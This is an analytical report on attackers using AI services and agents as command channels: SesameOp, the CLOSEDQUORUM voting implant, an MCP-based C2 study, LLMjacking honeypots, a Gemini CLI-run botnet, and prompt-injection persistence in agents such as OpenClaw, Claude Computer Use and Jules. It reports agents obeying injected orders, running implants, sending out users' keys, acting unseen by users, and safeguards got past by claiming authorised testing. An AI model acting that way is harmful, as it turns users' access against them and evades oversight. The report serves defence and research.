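The methods differ most in who owns the account, and this largely determines who can act.

| | Web assistant (Check Point) | Developer storage (SesameOp) | Agent memory (Darktrace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Laboratory demonstration | Seen in use, in one intrusion | Laboratory demonstration |
| Account or key | None | Key to an account the attacker used | Victim's own key, stolen |
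| What the model does | Fetches the page and repeats the order | Nothing | Works out how to carry out the order |
| Where orders wait | Attacker's website | OpenAI account | Memory store in the victim's workspace |
| Who can cut it at the service | The AI company, by restricting what the assistant fetches | OpenAI, by disabling the key or account | The victim or Anthropic, by revoking the key |
| What the attacker needs to resume | A new site or another assistant | A new key, and a way to get it to the malware | Another key that can reach memory stores |

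A victim of SesameOp could block OpenAI's API on its own network, but it needed OpenAI to close the account or find out what it held. A victim of Darktrace's method could check the log and revoke the key itself, if it knew where to look.

An attacker who stole an AI key from an infected machine can steal its replacement too if the developer puts the new key on that machine before anyone has cleaned it. Application Security Standards advises replacing AI keys as soon as a company discovers that a machine is compromised. The company should revoke the old key immediately, but hold back the new one until the machine is clean.

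The same page recommends restricting where a key can be used from, on platforms that allow it. This could be effective against Darktrace's method in particular, because the operator has to reach the memory store from outside the company. If the key worked only from the company's own network, the agent could still write its results, but the operator couldn't collect them directly. The operator would have to connect through the infected machine, which requires the kind of conventional channel the method is designed to avoid.

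Any organisation can also block an AI company's addresses, which causes little disruption if none of its staff use the service. A company whose programmers use Claude, for example, can probably block Grok. If an attacker uses the same AI service as the staff, blocking it would also stop the staff from using it, so defenders have the harder task of distinguishing the attacker's traffic from the staff's.

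### How much of this is new

Attackers were passing messages through trusted services long before AI companies offered any. The Hacker News notes that Check Point's method can be seen as no different from earlier campaigns that security researchers call "living off trusted sites". Sunil Varkey, a cybersecurity analyst quoted in a CSO Online article that longform.social reposted, compared the method to steganography, which hides messages inside innocent-looking content, and to "living off the land", in which intruders use software already on the victim's machine.

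The attackers behind SesameOp used OpenAI's storage as a place to leave encrypted text, much as they could have used a shared folder or a draft email. Its one advantage over those was that some organisations allowed traffic to OpenAI and few had learned to suspect it.

In Check Point's method, an AI assistant contacts the attacker's site on the malware's behalf, for a visitor the service can't identify. A shared folder only holds a message until someone collects it, and somebody has to own the folder. Translation websites have also long fetched pages for anonymous visitors, but an assistant can do it inside what looks like an ordinary conversation, on a service that many employees use every day.

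The benefit of not needing an account depends on how quickly attackers were losing accounts before. The long delays that Yao and colleagues found suggest that they were not losing them very quickly. If a free account usually lasts for months, an attacker has little reason to switch to a channel that depends on a chatbot repeating commands accurately. This may help explain why the method had appeared only in a laboratory when Check Point published it. Relays that don't need an account will become more attractive if providers start closing accounts much faster.

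Darktrace's title, *Living off the AI*, places its work in the older tradition, and the store with its three files is a conventional drop point. Two features of the attack are less familiar. The first is that the account belongs to the victim, so a check for uploads to a stranger's account, which could have caught PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork, would not flag this one. The second is that the legitimate program on the victim's machine can work out how to carry out an order, which an ordinary remote-access tool can't do. This second feature has more to do with who directs the attack than with how the messages travel.

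In all three cases, attackers benefit because organisations let AI traffic out and seldom inspect it. Sakshi Grover of the research firm IDC, quoted in the same longform.social repost, said that companies with unrestricted access to public AI services, and without inspection, identity controls or strong logging, are more exposed than many realise. Neither Grover nor Check Point said how many companies this describes. Companies can start to restrict and inspect this traffic without waiting for an AI provider, first by deciding which assistants their staff need.

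## Malware directed by AI models and agents

An ordinary implant makes few decisions. It reports what it finds over a command channel to a person, who chooses the next step. An AI model can make that choice instead. The implant then sends its reports to the model and carries out the model's instructions. The attacker's own server may only assign a broad task and collect the result, or there may be no such server.

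SesameOp also sent its traffic to an AI company, but its operator still wrote the orders. Until recently, AI mostly helped attackers work faster or on a larger scale, while a person directed the attack. Now an attacker can hand a whole phase of the attack to a machine, which continues while the attacker sleeps. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) calls this "effort displacement". The attacker then depends on a model that may refuse or make mistakes. If the model belongs to an AI company, that company also receives a record of the attack as it happens.

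### From writing code to choosing actions

The first programs of this kind used models to write code for tasks that their developers had already chosen. LAMEHUG, which attackers used in 2025, had a fixed set of these tasks. PROMPTFLUX, a code sample that Google described in November 2025, queried Gemini for new versions of its own code that antivirus software might not recognise. Google judged that the sample was still in development and found no sign that it could compromise a network.

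More examples followed in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google had seen some malware families request source code from Gemini while running. ThaiCERT's *Google Reports Hackers Using Gemini to Develop Malware and Conduct End-to-End Cyberattacks* (2026) names one of them, HonestCue, which used the code to run more malicious programs in memory.

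Malware that gets code from a model can be harder to recognise, because the suspicious part isn't in the file a scanner examines. But the attack still involves an operator and the attacker's server.

### Four models and a vote

CLOSEDQUORUM is a Windows implant designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Cisco Talos, the threat research group where Fetterman works, published its analysis of the implant on 22 September 2026. Fetterman describes it as, to Talos's knowledge, the first publicly documented Windows implant that lets commercial AI models choose its actions.

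The implant queries up to four models in turn: DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini. Each chooses a next action, and the implant carries out the most common choice. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) describes several of the options: starting three theft functions at once, hiding malicious code inside a different process, and making the implant persist on the machine. The analysed sample also had a "move" option, but no code to carry it out.

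The vote's main benefit seems to be reliability. According to Fetterman, having four providers makes a decision more likely even if one or two models refuse or don't respond. A vote can also discard one model's odd answer. DeepSeek has more influence than the other models because its choice wins any tie. When all four answer, DeepSeek's choice loses only if at least two other models pick the same alternative and none picks DeepSeek's.

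It is less clear that the models choose better than a fixed program would. The menu is short, and a programmer could order its options sensibly in advance. Password-stealing programs have long collected everything on a list and sent it without waiting for instructions. A model might adapt better to an unusual machine, but nobody has published a test showing that CLOSEDQUORUM does.

Nobody has publicly documented a complete run. Talos confirmed the decision loop by examining the program's code. It also found development versions with working slots where the developer could insert the AI providers' keys when building the program. The publicly circulating version had placeholder keys and a dummy webhook (a web address that programs can post messages to), so Talos couldn't observe the whole system working.

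CLOSEDQUORUM is therefore a code sample with no confirmed victims. Talos linked its developer to criminal forum posts, going back to 2025, about carding, the trade in stolen payment card details. These posts make it less likely that the program is a harmless student project, but they don't show that it has stolen anything. Paganini (2026) says in *CLOSEDQUORUM, the malware that asks four AI models what to do next* that it requires no human operator, which accurately describes its design but not an observed attack.

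Talos found the sample through its own project, CAIRN. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) describes CAIRN as an open-source framework for hunting malware that uses AI. If more people search with such tools, they will probably find more samples, even if criminals' interest in using AI this way doesn't grow. Five weeks after the CLOSEDQUORUM report, *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) reported that Talos had observed another AI-integrated command framework in the wild. "In the wild" means the framework was seen outside a laboratory, but that can cover anything from a file in circulation to an attack on a real company.

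### How the loop could fail

Removing the attacker's server also removes the human operator, who could switch providers or change the request when a provider stops responding. If every model fails, CLOSEDQUORUM can only wait and repeat the same process. Fetterman lists refusals, rate limits, badly formed answers and dependence on commercial services among the implant's weaknesses.

A provider can break part of the loop by closing the account linked to a key. The developer builds the keys into the implant, so investigators who obtain a working copy should be able to extract them and report them to the providers. Closing one account would remove one vote. As with SesameOp, the attacker would then have to get a new copy onto the infected machine, which is awkward because they have given up their usual way of reaching it.

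The short menu may also help providers. If every copy of the malware sends nearly the same question with the same list of options, a provider that has seen one copy could search its records for others. Open-ended requests would be harder to find because they might look like a system administrator's questions.

None of these measures cleans the infected machine. A dormant implant may still be there when a provider's service recovers, and the attacker still has any passwords the implant has already sent out. Talos advises defenders to look for combinations of suspicious behaviour instead of blocking domains, since many legitimate programs contact the same AI companies.

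### A command channel built on MCP

*Hiding in the AI Traffic* (Janjusevic, Baron Garcia and Kazerounian, 2025) describes a laboratory demonstration in which the model had much more freedom. Janjusevic was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the other two worked for Vectra AI, which sells network detection products. Their design keeps the attacker's server but uses it only to assign tasks and collect results. A public AI model does the detailed planning.

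The process has three steps:

1. An agent on the compromised machine contacts the attacker's server over MCP. It collects a task in plain English, such as finding the network folders that the machine can reach, and closes the connection.
2. The agent sends the task to a public model, which was Claude Opus 4.1 in the tests. The model returns commands, the agent runs them and sends back the output, and the exchange continues until the model considers the task complete.
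3. The agent contacts the attacker's server again and uploads a summary.

Most of the traffic therefore goes to Anthropic, which many companies already allow their staff to contact. The connection to the attacker's server is brief and can pass for a call to one of the many remote tools agents use. An ordinary implant would send all its output to the attacker's server, giving a defender watching that connection more traffic to examine.

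The server also keeps a shared record of what every agent has found. In one test, an agent on a Windows machine obtained login details, and the model classified one set as probably belonging to a network administrator. The server passed those details to an agent on a Linux machine elsewhere in the network, and that agent tried to log in to a more valuable system. A human team can do the same, but someone has to notice the connection and pass the details along.

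Janjusevic and colleagues say that their agents avoid the regular rhythm of beaconing by making contact when there is a task to collect or a result to deliver. An agent can deliver a result as soon as it finishes, but an agent that opens its own connections can't detect a waiting task unless it checks or keeps a connection open. The paper describes agents that check in at random intervals, and a server that expects to hear from each agent within a period of hours or days.

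The MCP design makes beaconing less frequent and less regular but doesn't eliminate it. Operators of conventional tools can do some of this too, as Cobalt Strike and the Google Sheets implant show. The MCP design also lets the agent do a lot of work between check-ins, because it doesn't need the operator's help with each command.

### The test against conventional tools

Janjusevic and colleagues ran their experiments in Vectra's cyber range, a simulated corporate network for practising attacks and defenses. It had separate zones for users, internet-facing servers, and internal servers and databases. Vectra's own product monitored the network. The range also collected logs, and used CrowdStrike and SentinelOne with their standard detection rules to detect attacks on individual machines.

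They compared their AI system with a person pursuing the same broad goals using conventional tools such as Cobalt Strike or Metasploit. The person issued more than 200 commands and took days, while the AI system started from a single instruction and finished in less than half an hour. Vectra's product detected the conventional implant's regular beaconing but did not detect the AI system. Security products on individual machines raised several alerts about the person and none about the AI system.

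The difference in speed is plausible because the agent didn't have to wait for a person to read each result, and several agents could work at once. But the paper variously gives the time as under an hour, under 30 minutes and under 15 minutes, without explaining whether these were different runs. It also says the operation needed no human intervention, although elsewhere it says a person stood by to watch for obviously wrong behavior. The agents sometimes pursued dead ends because of false model output, but they usually recovered quickly.

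The comparison does not isolate the new channel's effect on stealth, because the two attacks also differed in other ways. The human operator used noisier techniques and reused malicious files, while the agent relied mostly on tools already on the machine. That alone could explain some of the difference in alerts, and a careful person using the same built-in tools might also have avoided triggering alerts. The network traffic was compared with highly regular Cobalt Strike traffic, which is about the easiest kind of beaconing to find.

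The paper says that the agent's traffic is nearly indistinguishable from a developer's use of an AI coding tool. Its evidence is plots of the agent's traffic and a plausible argument about how developers work. It doesn't report testing whether a detector or a person could tell the agent's traffic from recordings of real developers. Parssegny and colleagues ran a test closer to this for Cobalt Strike, and their classifiers often recognised its traffic despite the disguise. Until someone does the same for this design, it is safer to say only that one product missed it.

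Vectra has little reason to invent a failure of its own product, which makes the miss more believable. But like any vendor, it benefits when a threat looks new and serious. Anthropic paid for the use of its models in the study, though this has no obvious bearing on whether Vectra's detector worked.

A second experiment tested the agent against Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which protects individual machines. The agent identified the product but failed to get around it. Defender raised no alerts, and Janjusevic and colleagues count the test as a success for their system's stealth. The agent reported that a Windows security feature had blocked its script, but the visible sign was a parsing error. A faulty script that never ran can produce the same error, and it would have given Defender little to detect.

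In one exercise, colleagues acting as defenders knew roughly when an attack would happen and tried to find it. This could have provided the most useful evidence. The paper says the exercise confirmed the agent's stealth, but it has only the placeholder "(here we can put our results)" where the result should be. Readers can't tell how many defenders took part, what they saw or how long they searched.

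The study shows that a model can run much of an intrusion through such a channel in a realistic practice network. Its claim that defenders would struggle to detect the attack is based on one network, one network detection product and an uncertain number of runs. A company that has rarely inspected its AI traffic should still take the claim seriously, because an attacker only needs to evade the target's defenses.

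### What the MCP study suggests for defense

Janjusevic and colleagues propose several countermeasures, such as looking for unusual patterns in MCP traffic and planting canary data (false information that exposes an intruder who uses it). Canary data may work especially well against AI-directed attacks, because an agent that tries every password it finds will probably try the false one too. After the exercise, the colleagues playing the defenders decided to record the commands run on their machines in more detail and to install a more advanced product for detecting suspicious behavior.

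The paper also describes, but doesn't test, defensive agents that would feed an intruder false data, create fake systems to distract it, or change firewall rules within seconds. An automated defender with authority to shut down services could do considerable damage if it mistook an ordinary event for an attack, so improving command records is a more sensible first step.

SesameOp encrypted its orders, so OpenAI couldn't read them. In the MCP design, the model has to be able to read the task and the results, so the AI provider can read them too. The provider could therefore recognise an intrusion in progress and close the account, an advantage that the paper gives little emphasis. The test provides little evidence of how likely this is, because the researchers told Claude that it was working in an authorised laboratory and should carry out every request. A criminal can make the same claim,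 but a provider may be able to check it.

Attackers could run a small model on the compromised machine, so that the agent would contact only the attacker's server and not the model provider. Janjusevic and colleagues suggest that models with 4 to 8 billion parameters might eventually be good enough if developers trained them for the purpose. However, even models this size might use enough memory and processing power to attract attention.

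### Attackers who borrow someone else's model

An attacker can also avoid the provider's scrutiny by using someone else's model. Many organisations run models on their own servers, and some leave them open to anyone on the internet. Others expose gateways connected to their paid accounts with AI companies. Security researchers call the theft of this access "LLMjacking", from "large language model". The victim pays for the attacker's use, and if the model runs on the victim's own server, no AI company can stop the attacker by closing an account.

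In the summer of 2026, a honeypot run by the security company Symantec caught an agent built for this purpose. The honeypot was a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attackers sent the decoy their full working instructions, evidently expecting a real model to follow them.

The attackers instructed the model to find new targets, break into them through common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. It could use about 74 tools and continue for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, explains that the model would plan the attacks while the attackers' own software carried out the scanning and break-ins. The hijacked model and the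 attacked systems would usually have different owners, each of whom would see only part of the operation.

Symantec's evidence is better than a file in a malware collection because real operators tried to use this agent. But it doesn't establish that the agent succeeded anywhere. The honeypot didn't run any of the tools, and although the instructions set a limit of 100,000 steps, nobody observed the agent taking that many. A model has many opportunities to lose track of its task over a long sequence of actions, and Symantec couldn't observe how well this agent would handle one.

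The honeypot also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. According to Markovic, most of the requests came from people or programs looking for exposed models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files. The totals therefore don't measure the size of the agent's operation. Many parties seem to be interested in free access to AI, but these figures don't show how many of them want it for directing attacks.

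Other researchers have observed similar attacks. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who used its decoy models between March and May 2026. Two were running automated penetration-testing tools, and the third was using a version of OpenAI's Codex agent with instructions meant to suppress refusals. On 12 June, Sysdig, another security company, observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool.

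Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly reachable installations of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, in more than 130 countries. The count doesn't show how many run a model capable of planning an attack. Many people use Ollama to run small models on ordinary computers, and those models might be of little help in an attack that takes thousands of steps.

Attackers also search for exposed MCP servers, which can be more dangerous than an exposed model alone because they may connect to a company's files and databases. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that by the end of January 2026, these searches made up 60% of the attack traffic Pillar Security was recording. Pillar attributed the searches to a different group from the one behind the LLMjacking campaign it was also following.

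The owner of an exposed model can stop attackers from using it by requiring a login, but this won't stop the attack for long if they can find another open model. Poireault notes that none of the individual techniques in Symantec's case was new. The agent combined them so that someone with less skill could set a goal and leave the software to pursue it.

### A botnet run through Gemini CLI

*Six Minutes to Compromise*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes a more modest case with confirmed victims. It analyses more than 200 session logs, dated 19 March to 21 April 2026, from a Russian-speaking criminal who used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The logs show the criminal using the agent to run a botnet, a group of compromised machines under common control. The botnet consisted of eight computers at a dental clinic and gave access to the clinic's patient-management database.

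In this case, the AI was on the attacker's side of the command channel. The implants were simple scripts that contacted a conventional server every five seconds, which is ordinary but fairly frequent beaconing. The criminal typed requests in Russian, for example to list the machines that were online or the files on a doctor's computer. Gemini CLI turned the requests into commands, sent them through the server and reported the results. A defender at the clinic would have seen no AI traffic from the attack, because none of the infected machines contacted a model.

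On 23 March, security products had begun to block the criminal's old set-up, so he told the agent to study a guide to moving the botnet and then carry out the move. A new server was running six minutes later, but about an hour and a half after that, the agent reported that no infected machines had connected. It eventually found that traffic was going to both the old server and the new one, and told the criminal to shut down the old one. All the machines were back two hours and forty minutes after the first instruction, a period that included a break the criminal took.

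That is still quick for one person, and he did none of the debugging himself. Trend Micro calculates that the AI wrote 89% of the text in the logs and he wrote the rest. It credits the AI with all the coding and 90% of the work of diagnosing problems. The proportion of text is a poor measure of who was in charge, since coding agents produce long answers to short requests. The criminal chose the targets and the goals, and the agent waited for his instructions between tasks. The agent also made suggestions he hadn't asked for, including 59 during the move.

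Gemini's safeguards blocked some of the criminal's requests but not others. His standing instructions described the agent as an authorised security tester, and it usually complied. It refused when he asked for a program that would spread by itself and infect as many machines as possible. When he couldn't get around a refusal, he moved on to something else. The agent sometimes declined a request but suggested how he could do the work by hand.

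His other projects show similar limits. Gemini generated likely variations of people's old passwords, and a few gave access to WordPress administration pages. An attempt to enter a company's network with stolen passwords failed after the session grew so long that the model lost track of the task. This weakness would matter more for an agent meant to run for 100,000 steps without supervision.

Trend Micro argues that taking down a server will achieve less if attackers can rebuild so quickly. The criminal's instructions for running and moving the botnet, including the text meant to overcome Gemini's safeguards, fit in three files totaling about 5 KB. Someone else with those files could set up a similar botnet with little training.

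A new server is only useful if the infected machines can find it, though. Traffic was reaching both servers on 23 March, which suggests that the machines were still using the same web address and the criminal had only changed the server behind it. If defenders had disabled that address as well as the server, rebuilding the server in six minutes wouldn't have brought the machines back. Trend Micro therefore recommends combining takedowns with network blocking and monitoring for attempts to reconnect. Somebody would also have had to remove the implants from eight computers at the clinic, and the attacker couldn't have reversed that by changing the server.

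## Hijacked agents that take orders from an attacker

An attacker may not need an implant if the victim already runs an agent. Text that the agent reads can make it check an outside server for orders and carry them out with whatever access its owner has given it. In Trend Micro's case, by contrast, the criminal gave orders in plain Russian to his own agent and still needed an implant on each of the clinic's computers.

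All known examples of such control are laboratory demonstrations. They show that an attacker can take control of an agent, but the attacker also needs the agent to keep obeying, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

### How text becomes a standing order

The attack starts while the agent is doing ordinary work for its user, such as summarising a web page or sorting email. The page or message contains hidden instructions that tell the agent to save something, such as a new rule in its memory or an extra item on its list of regular tasks. A simple prompt injection, by contrast, tries to trigger a single harmful act. The agent finishes the user's job, and the user may notice nothing.

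Later, when the agent loads its memory or works through its task list, the saved instruction looks like one of the user's own. It sends the agent to an address where the attacker leaves orders. The agent reads the latest order, carries it out and returns the result, then repeats this in the next conversation or scheduled run.

*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, February 2026) demonstrates the whole sequence. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems. In their test, a user asked OpenClaw to summarise a malicious web page. The page made the agent download and run a script, which added instructions to the file where OpenClaw keeps its regular tasks. OpenClaw works through that file every 30 minutes by default, and each time it now checked the researchers' server for orders. One order made it send them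 the user's stored API keys and access tokens. OpenClaw didn't ask the user to approve any of this.

Darktrace's researchers also turned a victim's agent into an implant, but they had taken over the machine first and started the agent themselves. In HiddenLayer's test, the user started the agent and the attacker only had to publish a web page. MITRE (2026) lists HiddenLayer's test as "Command & Control via Prompt Injection" in an investigation of attacks on OpenClaw.

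Security engineers have long tried to stop programs from changing their own instructions as they run. McCauley and colleagues point out that OpenClaw allows this, because it builds its standing instructions partly from text files that the agent can edit. This is convenient for users who want the assistant to remember things, but it also means that anyone who can influence what the agent writes to those files can influence how it behaves later.

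### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain is a model that divides an attack into stages, so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. Four researchers proposed one for promptware in January 2026, with seven stages:

1. Initial access: the agent reads the attacker's instructions, usually in outside content.
2. Privilege escalation: the instructions get past the model's training to refuse such requests, which is often called jailbreaking.
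3. Reconnaissance: the agent finds out which files, tools and accounts it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive, so the attacker doesn't have to inject them again.
5. Command and control: the agent fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other agents, users, programs or devices.
7. Actions on objective: the agent steals data, sends fraudulent messages, runs malicious code or does whatever else the attacker wanted.

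An attack can skip stages. For example, many promptware attacks need no reconnaissance because the attacker wrote the instructions for a particular product and already knew what it could do.

Persistence takes two forms in this model. In the weaker form, the instructions sit in a document, email or calendar entry, and take effect only if the agent retrieves that item again. A malicious calendar entry, for example, might have no effect for weeks, until the user asks about that day. In the stronger form, the instructions enter the agent's long-term memory, which the product adds to every conversation. Scheduled tasks, which OpenClaw and similar agents now offer, can run without the user being present.

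In this model, command and control requires persistence and an agent that fetches untrusted content from the internet. Fetching that content lets the attacker change the agent's orders. SpAIware, a September 2024 attack on ChatGPT, achieved persistence by planting a memory that made ChatGPT keep sending the user's conversations to the attacker. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), which breaks attacks down into components, records SpAIware's return channel as a web address that the attacker controlled. However, the attacker couldn't give ChatGPT a new task without infecting it again.

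The model's creators applied it to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They report in their abstract that at least 21 attacks crossed four or more stages, but their detailed table lists 22. None of the 22 are from 2023, seven are from 2024, and 15 are from 2025 or January 2026. No attack crossed more than five stages.

Four stages are easier to reach than they sound. All 36 attacks had initial access and an action on objective, and 33 had what the review counts as privilege escalation, which may be only text telling the model to override its instructions. Those 33 needed only one more stage to reach four, and a malicious email that stayed in the inbox could count as persistence. Most of the entries are also researchers' demonstrations, so part of the increase reflects what researchers chose to try.

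Command and control through prompts remained rare, appearing in only two of the 36 attacks. One was a 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT, and the other was Reprompt, which the security company Varonis published in January 2026. In Reprompt, a victim clicked a link to Microsoft Copilot, and Copilot then kept fetching new prompts from the attacker's server. The attack did not persist beyond that session, so it only loosely fits the model's description of persistence as a foothold that carries over between sessions.

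The review ended just before HiddenLayer's test. It also found that attackers who got an agent to run code usually switched to conventional malware for the rest of the attack.

### Agents that install ordinary malware

Johann Rehberger, the researcher who attacked Claude Code's auto mode, has demonstrated both kinds of control on his blog, Embrace The Red. In October 2024, he tested Claude Computer Use, a new beta product that let Claude operate a computer through its screen and shell. His post *ZombAIs* describes how a web page made Claude install an implant built with Sliver, a tool that security testers use for much the same purpose as Cobalt Strike.

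Claude objected to his first attempts, in which the page contained instructions to download the file with a shell command. It accepted a simpler instruction to download the file in the browser and open it. A human victim might have given up when the file wasn't in the expected folder, but Claude searched for it, changed its permissions so that it could run, and launched it. Anthropic had warned users about this kind of risk in the product's documentation.

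Rehberger repeated the idea in May 2025 with Jules, Google's coding agent. Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent* reports that he put the instructions in a GitHub issue, a public note about a problem in a software project, and asked Jules to look at it. Jules drew up a plan that included downloading and running a Sliver implant. The user could have rejected the plan, but Jules approved it automatically after a short wait, at first 20 seconds and later 120. Jules had unrestricted internet access, so nothing stopped it from downloading the implant or stopped the implant from connecting to Rehberger's server.

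He reported the attack to Google on 1 June. Google closed the report on 13 June, saying its team was already tracking the issue. It didn't answer his questions about when it would act.

In both tests, Rehberger needed Claude or Jules only to get the implant running. After that, he had an ordinary command channel. Deleting the agent's memory would not have removed the implant, but security software on the machine could have looked for it as it does for other malware. Rehberger noted that companies would need to work out how to run such software on the machines their coding agents use.

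### Agents controlled by prompts alone

The ChatGPT demonstration did not install anything. According to Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, Rehberger reported it to OpenAI in early October 2024. A user opened a malicious page with ChatGPT, which saved the attacker's instructions in its long-term memory. At the start of later conversations, ChatGPT read new orders that Rehberger had posted on GitHub. He had planned one check-in a day but made them more frequent for the demonstration.

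His orders changed the memories ChatGPT stored about the user, including the user's name and age, and made it generate a picture based on those false memories. These demonstrations were harmless, and he was limited by ChatGPT's tools. It could browse the web, store memories and generate images, but it wasn't running commands on the user's computer.

Rehberger used GitHub because it was one of the sites OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to open. He could send orders through it but couldn't use it to receive stolen data, because he couldn't see GitHub's records of what ChatGPT had requested. For that, he found another permitted service, a cloud storage provider that shows its customers the requests they receive. As in Check Point's relay, the AI company's servers visited the page with the orders, so the visit wasn't visible from the victim's network.

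Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* updated the method in March 2026. Agent Commander is a server where hijacked agents check in for tasks, which the operator writes in ordinary language. Rehberger enrolled three agents by hijacking OpenClaw with an email that required no action from the user, Kimi Claw with a document that the user asked about, and NanoClaw with a website.

In OpenClaw, Rehberger planted his instruction in the same task list that HiddenLayer had used. The agent works through this list at each "heartbeat". A heartbeat can finish without sending the user a message, and Rehberger found it surprisingly easy to keep users from being notified. NanoClaw has no heartbeat, so the attack used a scheduled task instead.

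In one test, he asked OpenClaw to open its Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it to his server. He didn't have to tell it how. Other tasks he suggests include summarising everything of interest on a machine in one go and watching other people's websites for changes.

| Demonstration | What hijacked the agent | What took orders afterwards | How control lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use, October 2024 | Web page | Sliver implant | The implant's own connection |
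| ChatGPT, October 2024 | Web page | ChatGPT | Long-term memory |
| Jules, May 2025 | GitHub issue | Sliver implant | The implant's own connection |
| OpenClaw (HiddenLayer), February 2026 | Web page | OpenClaw | Regular task list, altered by a script |
| Agent Commander, March 2026 | Email, document or web page | OpenClaw, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw | Heartbeat or scheduled task |

HiddenLayer's attack falls between the two kinds. A script that security software could detect planted the instruction, but the agent then took its orders from text. An attacker can also switch from one kind to the other. If a prompt-controlled agent has a shell, the attacker can order it to install an ordinary implant at any time.

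Prompt-only control leaves fewer traces for conventional security software to find. A few sentences in a notes file don't match any malware signature, and the user installed the program that acts on them. This method also works against assistants that can't run code but can read a mailbox. But the attacker depends on a model that interprets each order anew, and the owner can end the attack by switching off the agent or by finding and deleting the planted text.

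### How reliably hijacked agents obey

Some of the agents Rehberger hijacked followed the heartbeat instructions only partially, and one eventually ignored them altogether. One OpenClaw agent identified the planted instruction some time after the attack, while it was condensing the day's notes into a memory file. He found Claude Opus 4.6 better at catching attacks than other models, although he could get past it reliably after some testing. NanoClaw was very easy to hijack because it used a much older model by default when he tested it.

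These are one person's observations, without counts of agents or attempts. Rehberger writes that an attack might succeed about 50% of the time, but he says the number is random. His account of the failures is still fairly credible because he was trying to make the attack work.

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more systematic test. The researchers built 12 personal-assistant scenarios, such as banking, email and travel booking, and ran them on Nanobot, an open-source agent similar to OpenClaw. In 30 attacks, the injected text was meant to add a scheduled task. In another 36, it was meant to plant a memory that would take effect when the user later asked about a related subject. The researchers then started a fresh session five times to see whether the agent acted on what it had saved.

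The table gives the number of attacks that succeeded at each point.

| Model | Scheduled tasks planted (of 30) | Acted on in round 1 | Acted on in round 5 | Memories planted (of 36) | Acted on in round 1 | Acted on in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 11 | 13 |
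| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 16 | 15 |

The models differed greatly in how often they saved the attacker's instruction, but much less in how often they followed it afterwards. Every model usually carried out a scheduled task once it was in place. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the instruction least often, but they were no better at recognising a planted task later. That finding rests on very few cases for these two models, and GPT-5.4's only planted task failed to run in the fourth round.

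Xu and colleagues conclude that planted instructions don't lose their effect over time. That is roughly right over five rounds, although three of the five models carried out slightly fewer scheduled tasks in the last round than in the first. Five heartbeats would take about two and a half hours at OpenClaw's default interval, so the test doesn't contradict Rehberger's report of an agent that stopped obeying after a while. His agents also kept accumulating notes and other history, whereas each benchmark round started with a clean conversation. An agent that rereads its own notes has more chances to notice something odd, but also more material that could distract it.

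The high rate of obedience is partly due to Nanobot's design. Its heartbeat message instructs the agent to carry out each task exactly as written without asking for confirmation, and its memory file comes with a similar instruction. The model is following its standing instructions when it acts on text that it wrote itself. GLM-5 was the most cautious with planted memories. It asked the user before contacting addresses that didn't look internal, which also made it less useful for legitimate work.

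In a further test on three of the models, Xu and colleagues told the agents at the start of each session that they could inspect their saved files and delete anything suspicious. None of the agents deleted or changed any entries, so Rehberger's one OpenClaw agent that spotted the planted text looks like a lucky exception.

The same model can be considerably safer in one agent program than in another. When the researchers repeated the memory attacks on Hermes, another open-source agent, with four of the models, the success rate fell from 52.8% to 27.8% for Qwen3 and from 22.2% to 5.6% for Claude. Hermes's scanner for malicious text in memory matched none of the 89 attack files. Xu and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to the models being more suspicious when Hermes offered them a wider set of tools.

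This benchmark provides limited evidence about command channels. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer models by the time it appeared. The planted memories were always relevant to the user's next request, which would often not be true in practice. Most importantly, the saved instructions were fixed, typically telling the agent to send certain data to a certain address. An agent under remote control must also fetch and accept each new order, which gives the model another chance to refuse. It might agree to send a routine status report but refuse to break into another machine. Nobody has published comparable success rates for a long series of changing orders.

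Rehberger warns against running the heartbeat on a cheaper model than the one used for conversation, a common way to save money, and suggests making heartbeats less frequent instead. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger model wouldn't reliably refuse a task already on the list. It could still help, because the agent may read new email during a heartbeat, and the stronger models were much less likely to save the attacker's instruction.

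### Spread from one agent to another

An attacker who controls one agent may be able to use it to reach other agents. The agent can send messages that its owner's contacts trust, and some of those contacts have agents that read their messages.

Researchers have built several programs that spread this way in laboratories. *AgentHopper*, which Rehberger published on Embrace The Red, moved between coding agents through shared code repositories. Vendors have since patched the vulnerabilities it relied on, but Rehberger notes that users can recreate similar conditions by giving their agents too many privileges. In *AgentWorm* (2026), the infected agent saved one instruction to run at the start of each session, so that the attack persisted, and another that made it pass the attack on in its routine messages to other agents.

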